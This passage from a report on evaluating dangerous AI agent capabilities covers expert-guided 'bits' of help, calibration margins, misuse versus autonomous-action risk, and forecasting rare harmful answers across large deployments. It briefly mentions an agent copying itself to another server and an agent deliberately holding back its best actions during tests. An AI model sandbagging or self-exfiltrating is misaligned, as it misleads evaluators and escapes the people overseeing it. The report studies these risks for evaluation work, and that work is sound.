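The calibration study could provide a safety margin to multiply each estimate by. With 19 calibration tasks, the margin could be the largest ratio of true rate to estimate among them. If a new task is similar enough to those tasks to count as a random draw from the same pool, the chance that its ratio exceeds the margin is at most 1 in 20, whatever the distribution of the errors.

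For expert bits, however, such a margin would be useless. The worst error in the 2024 test was a factor of at least 500. With a margin of 500, an estimate below 1 in 500,000 would count as proof that the true rate is under 1 in 1,000. But every 20-step task gives an estimate below 1 in a million, even if the expert accepts the agent's first action each time. The rule would therefore clear any long task the agent finished, however little help it needed. A margin could work only with a formula that handled easy steps correctly.

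A failed guided run isn't much reassurance either. If each sampled action has probability q of making progress, the chance that none of 16 independent samples does is (1 − q)^16, which is 5% when q is 17%. So an agent that gets past a step one time in six could still produce a list with no acceptable action at that step. If the rest of the task is easy, it could complete the whole task nearly one time in six.

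The evaluator can reduce this limit by sampling more actions at the step where the run failed. If none is acceptable, the upper limit on q falls to 4.6% with 64 samples, 1% with 300 and 0.1% with 3,000. Sampling 3,000 actions takes far less computing than 3,000 complete runs, but an expert would need about 50 hours to judge each action separately. The limit applies only to that step as the guided run reached it. On its own, the agent might arrive there with different files and notes, or avoid the step.

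The calculation also assumes that the expert never overlooks a workable action. If the expert recognises only half of them, the limit rises from 17% to 34%.

End-to-end runs avoid the expert's errors, but establishing a very low upper bound on the agent's chance of succeeding alone takes more runs than most evaluators can do. Testing milestones takes far fewer trials, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasise that these trials don't test whether the prepared starting states are at least as favourable as those the agent would reach alone.

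### Autonomous action and misuse

Which success rate matters depends on who would be working with the agent. If the concern is that an agent might act on its own, for example by copying itself to another server, no expert will be choosing its actions, so what matters is its unaided success rate and how many attempts it could make. Success in a guided run shows only that the model can propose every action on at least one route to completing the task.

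An agent might also hold back during a test. An expert can choose only from what the agent proposes, so an agent that deliberately left out the best actions would seem to need a great deal of help. Bits alone can't show whether an agent is unable to do the task or unwilling. Redwood Research describes training the model on the dangerous task as one way to remove deliberate underperformance, and discusses several conditions under which that fails.

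If the threat is a skilled person misusing the model, the evaluator should report the assisted success rate without correcting for the expert's choices. Someone who uses a model to attack a network will also read its suggestions, discard the bad ones and ask again. In the earlier five-step example, the agent succeeded in about three of every 10 million runs alone and in 5.5% of runs with a flawless expert, so the evaluator should report 5.5%.

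For this use, the evaluator can estimate the rate by counting completed runs, without converting from bits. But the rate depends on the person choosing among the model's suggestions as well as on the model. If that person couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones and picked at random, the rate would fall back to three in 10 million. AISI therefore treats elicitation partly as a way to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

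Redwood Research says the people in such a test should be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch all the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack. The team could not stand in for everyone who will ever work on an openly released model, because methods for using the model keep improving. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as those methods change.

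Expert best-of-N also restricts its experts to choosing among actions the model suggests. A real attacker of the same skill could edit and combine those suggestions, so the guided success rate probably underestimates how often such an attacker would succeed with the model's help. A better test would let people use the model however they liked.

Calibration would also need a comparison group working without the model. If experts complete a task 60% of the time with ordinary tools and 62% with the model added, the high assisted rate mostly reflects the experts' own ability. If novices go from 1% to 20%, the model has created a new risk, even though they still succeed much less often than the experts. Expert best-of-N has no such comparison group, so its bits don't measure how much the model raises the success rate.

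### Small rates and large numbers of attempts

Even a very low success rate can matter once many people use a model. At 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a million attempts produce 100 successes on average. If the estimate from expert bits were 40 times too low, the forecast would be only two or three successes.

The average of 100 successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the chance of no successes does. If the attempts are independent, that chance is practically zero. Suppose that 10,000 people each make 100 attempts, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having found a prompt that always works. The average is still 100 successes, but there is a 37% chance that nobody has found such a prompt and every attempt fails.

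Upper limits from small tests don't rule out successes at this scale. The 40 failed milestone trials from the "Implement paper" task give an upper limit of about 1 in 16,600 on the chance of success per attempt, under favourable assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this keeps the chance of any success below 1% for up to 166 complete independent attempts. Over a million attempts, the same limit allows an average of 60 successes.

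Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast the risk of rare harmful answers from small tests. They started from the fact that prompts differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer, and a few unusually effective prompts often account for most of the risk. A larger deployment will contain more extreme prompts than any test set.

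The method measures the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt and keeps the ten highest. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability among n prompts falls as a power of n. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Suppose the highest probability is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, among 100 prompts and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, among 1,000. The negative logarithm halves from 8 to 4 when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is e⁻², or 14%, for 10,000 prompts and e⁻¹, or 37%, for 100,000.

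In their main experiments, the researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability actually found. Across all the sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 test prompts and up to 90,000 prompts in the simulated deployment, 72% of forecasts were that close.

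The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure above, the remaining forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For safety, underestimating is worse than overestimating. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts.

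Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets a single reply. This chance could be high even when no individual prompt was likely to produce a harmful answer. They used 1,000 test prompts to forecast deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, and their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These results cover single replies, and most of them rely on a shortcut that isn't available for agents. The researchers chose one harmful sentence in advance and read its probability directly from the model, so they could measure extremely small values without waiting for the sentence to appear. An agent can complete a task through countless sequences of actions, so the evaluator has to estimate the success rate for each prompt from repeated runs. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each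 of 10,000 prompts. They predicted the change in 75% of the cases where no test prompt worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did. Doing the same for an agent would take at least a million complete runs.

The method would therefore complement, not replace, a calibrated measure of help. If evaluators could estimate an agent's success rate for each of several hundred prompts with few resources, they could forecast the rate for the best prompt in a much larger set. A study that uses one prompt per task can't show how much higher that rate would be.

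The forecasts also reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume people will keep using the same kinds of prompts. Attackers who learn from their failures and share what works would break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test how much less accurate the forecasts would then be.
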